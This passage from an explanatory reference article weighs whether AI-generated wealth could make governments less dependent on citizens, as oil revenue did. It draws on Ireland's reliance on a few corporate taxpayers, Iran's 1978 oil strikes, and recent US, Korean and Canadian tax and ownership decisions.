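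Other countries make the role of institutions less clear. *Natural Resources* (van der Ploeg, 2011) lists Botswana with Norway as a success. Botswana's democratic institutions were new when prospectors found its first big diamond deposit in 1967, a year after independence. The country has held regular elections since independence, although one party won all of them until 2024. Venezuela held competitive elections for four decades from 1958 but later became an autocracy, while oil still brought in most of its export income. Strong institutions probably improve a country's chances, but decades of elections don't guarantee that those institutions will last.

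### How AI income differs from oil income

Oil in the ground usually belongs to the state, whereas AI income mostly goes to private companies. A government has to tax that income before spending it, and profits, unlike oil fields, can be moved to another country. This difference matters if Andersen and Ross are right that oil harmed democracy only after governments took the profits from foreign companies. As long as AI companies keep most of their profits, the government can't become independent of everyone else.

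But the government could become dependent on the companies. By the logic of bargaining, a government listens to whoever pays it, and ten companies can coordinate a threat far more easily than 50 million workers. Ireland is a mild example. Ten corporate groups pay more than half of its corporate tax, or about a tenth of all its tax revenue (calculated for this reference from the 2023 OECD figures). In 2016, the European Commission ordered Ireland to collect up to 13 billion euros in unpaid tax from Apple. The Irish government joined Apple in fighting the order in court and lost in 2024. It said it was defending its tax rules, and Apple also employed thousands of people in Ireland.

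Ireland has remained a healthy democracy, and it has begun saving part of its corporate tax revenue in public funds. Its reliance on a few companies for this revenue has affected how it taxes them much more than the fairness of its elections. A larger AI industry could extend that influence to labor law, energy policy and the size of any payment to citizens.

Public ownership would make the government less dependent on private companies, but it would also make AI revenue more like oil revenue. Ross's review describes a study of five former Soviet republics which found that oil weakened state institutions only where the government dominated the industry. Paying citizens directly from the ownership stake, under rules that are hard to change, would leave politicians less money for patronage. An ordinary law is not enough, since it did not prevent cuts to Alaska's dividend.

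The rentier problem also depends on where the profits are. It would be greatest in the United States and China, where the leading AI companies are based. Most other governments would probably keep relying on local taxpayers, but they might lose control in a different way if they came to depend on payments from one of those two countries.

Iran's revolution illustrates Drago and Laine's point that oil states still need workers and soldiers. The shah's government had enormous oil revenues, but in late 1978, strikes by oil workers cut production from nearly 6 million barrels a day to less than 1 million. The following February, the army declared itself neutral, and the government fell. If machines had run the oil fields and AI had controlled the weapons, neither the workers nor the soldiers could have brought it down.

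Kulveit and colleagues think AI surveillance could also help governments detect and stop unrest before it grows. The comparison to rentier states may therefore be too optimistic, because rulers of those states still have to worry about strikes and mutinies. The outcome would get worse as governments automate more of their police and armies. A country could limit this by requiring human approval for the use of force and by spreading that responsibility among many people instead of a small office.

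Two differences make AI less dangerous than oil. Automation would reach many countries where people already have the vote, independent courts and experience in using both, whereas many oil states had few such protections from the start. Supporting everyone could also become much cheaper. A program that costs 20 percent of output today would cost 3.3 percent if the economy grew sixfold and the program's purchasing power stayed the same (calculated for this reference). Even a government under little pressure might pay that to keep the peace. The lower cost makes a decent income more likely, but it doesn't give people more say over how the government treats them.

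### What governments have done so far

Governments have recently made several decisions about who owns and taxes the machines, although most were not meant to prepare for AI. In 2017, South Korea cut a tax credit for automation equipment by up to two percentage points. Newspapers called this the world's first robot tax, although it only made a subsidy slightly smaller.

The United States has moved in the other direction. Its 2025 tax law permanently lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment, including servers, in the year they buy it. Companies could already deduct wages this way, but wages also carry payroll taxes. An employer and worker together pay $15,300 in payroll taxes on a $100,000 salary, while no payroll tax is due on a server of the same price (calculated for this reference).

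The same law created investment accounts for children, and the government deposits 1,000 dollars for each American born from 2025 through 2028. The money goes into funds that hold American shares, so the program is a small version of universal basic capital. With a 5 percent return after inflation, the deposit would be worth about 2,400 dollars when the child turned 18. At around 3.6 million births a year, the program costs about 0.01 percent of GDP (this figure and the 2,400 dollars were calculated for this reference). The program shows that broad ownership can win votes in a legislature, but it is too small to replace anybody's wages.

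In August 2025, the US government took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel for 8.9 billion dollars, mostly by converting grants it had already awarded. That is about 26 dollars per American (calculated for this reference). No rule entitles citizens to a share of the gains.

Foreign pressure can keep a government from taxing technology companies even when it has reason to act for its citizens. Canada planned to collect a 3 percent digital services tax for the first time on June 30, 2025. Three days earlier, President Trump broke off trade talks because of the tax, and Canada dropped it the night before it was due. The government still depended on Canadian workers and voters, but it also depended on access to the American market.

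Voters and legislators can still impose rules on AI companies at home, as Illinois did when it barred AI from providing therapy. In 2025, AI executives and investors started Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than 100 million dollars to support candidates who favored light regulation. Spending on this scale gives the industry unusual influence, but it also shows that these donors evidently think votes still affect policy.

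The American elections of November 2026 can't show how a government treats citizens whose work it no longer needs. Most voters still lived on wages, or on pensions and benefits that workers' taxes helped to pay for, and the federal government still got most of its revenue from labor. A better test would be whether legislators protect payments to citizens after the share of revenue from wages has fallen far. But if the payments proved too easy to cut, people would by then have less bargaining power to restore them.
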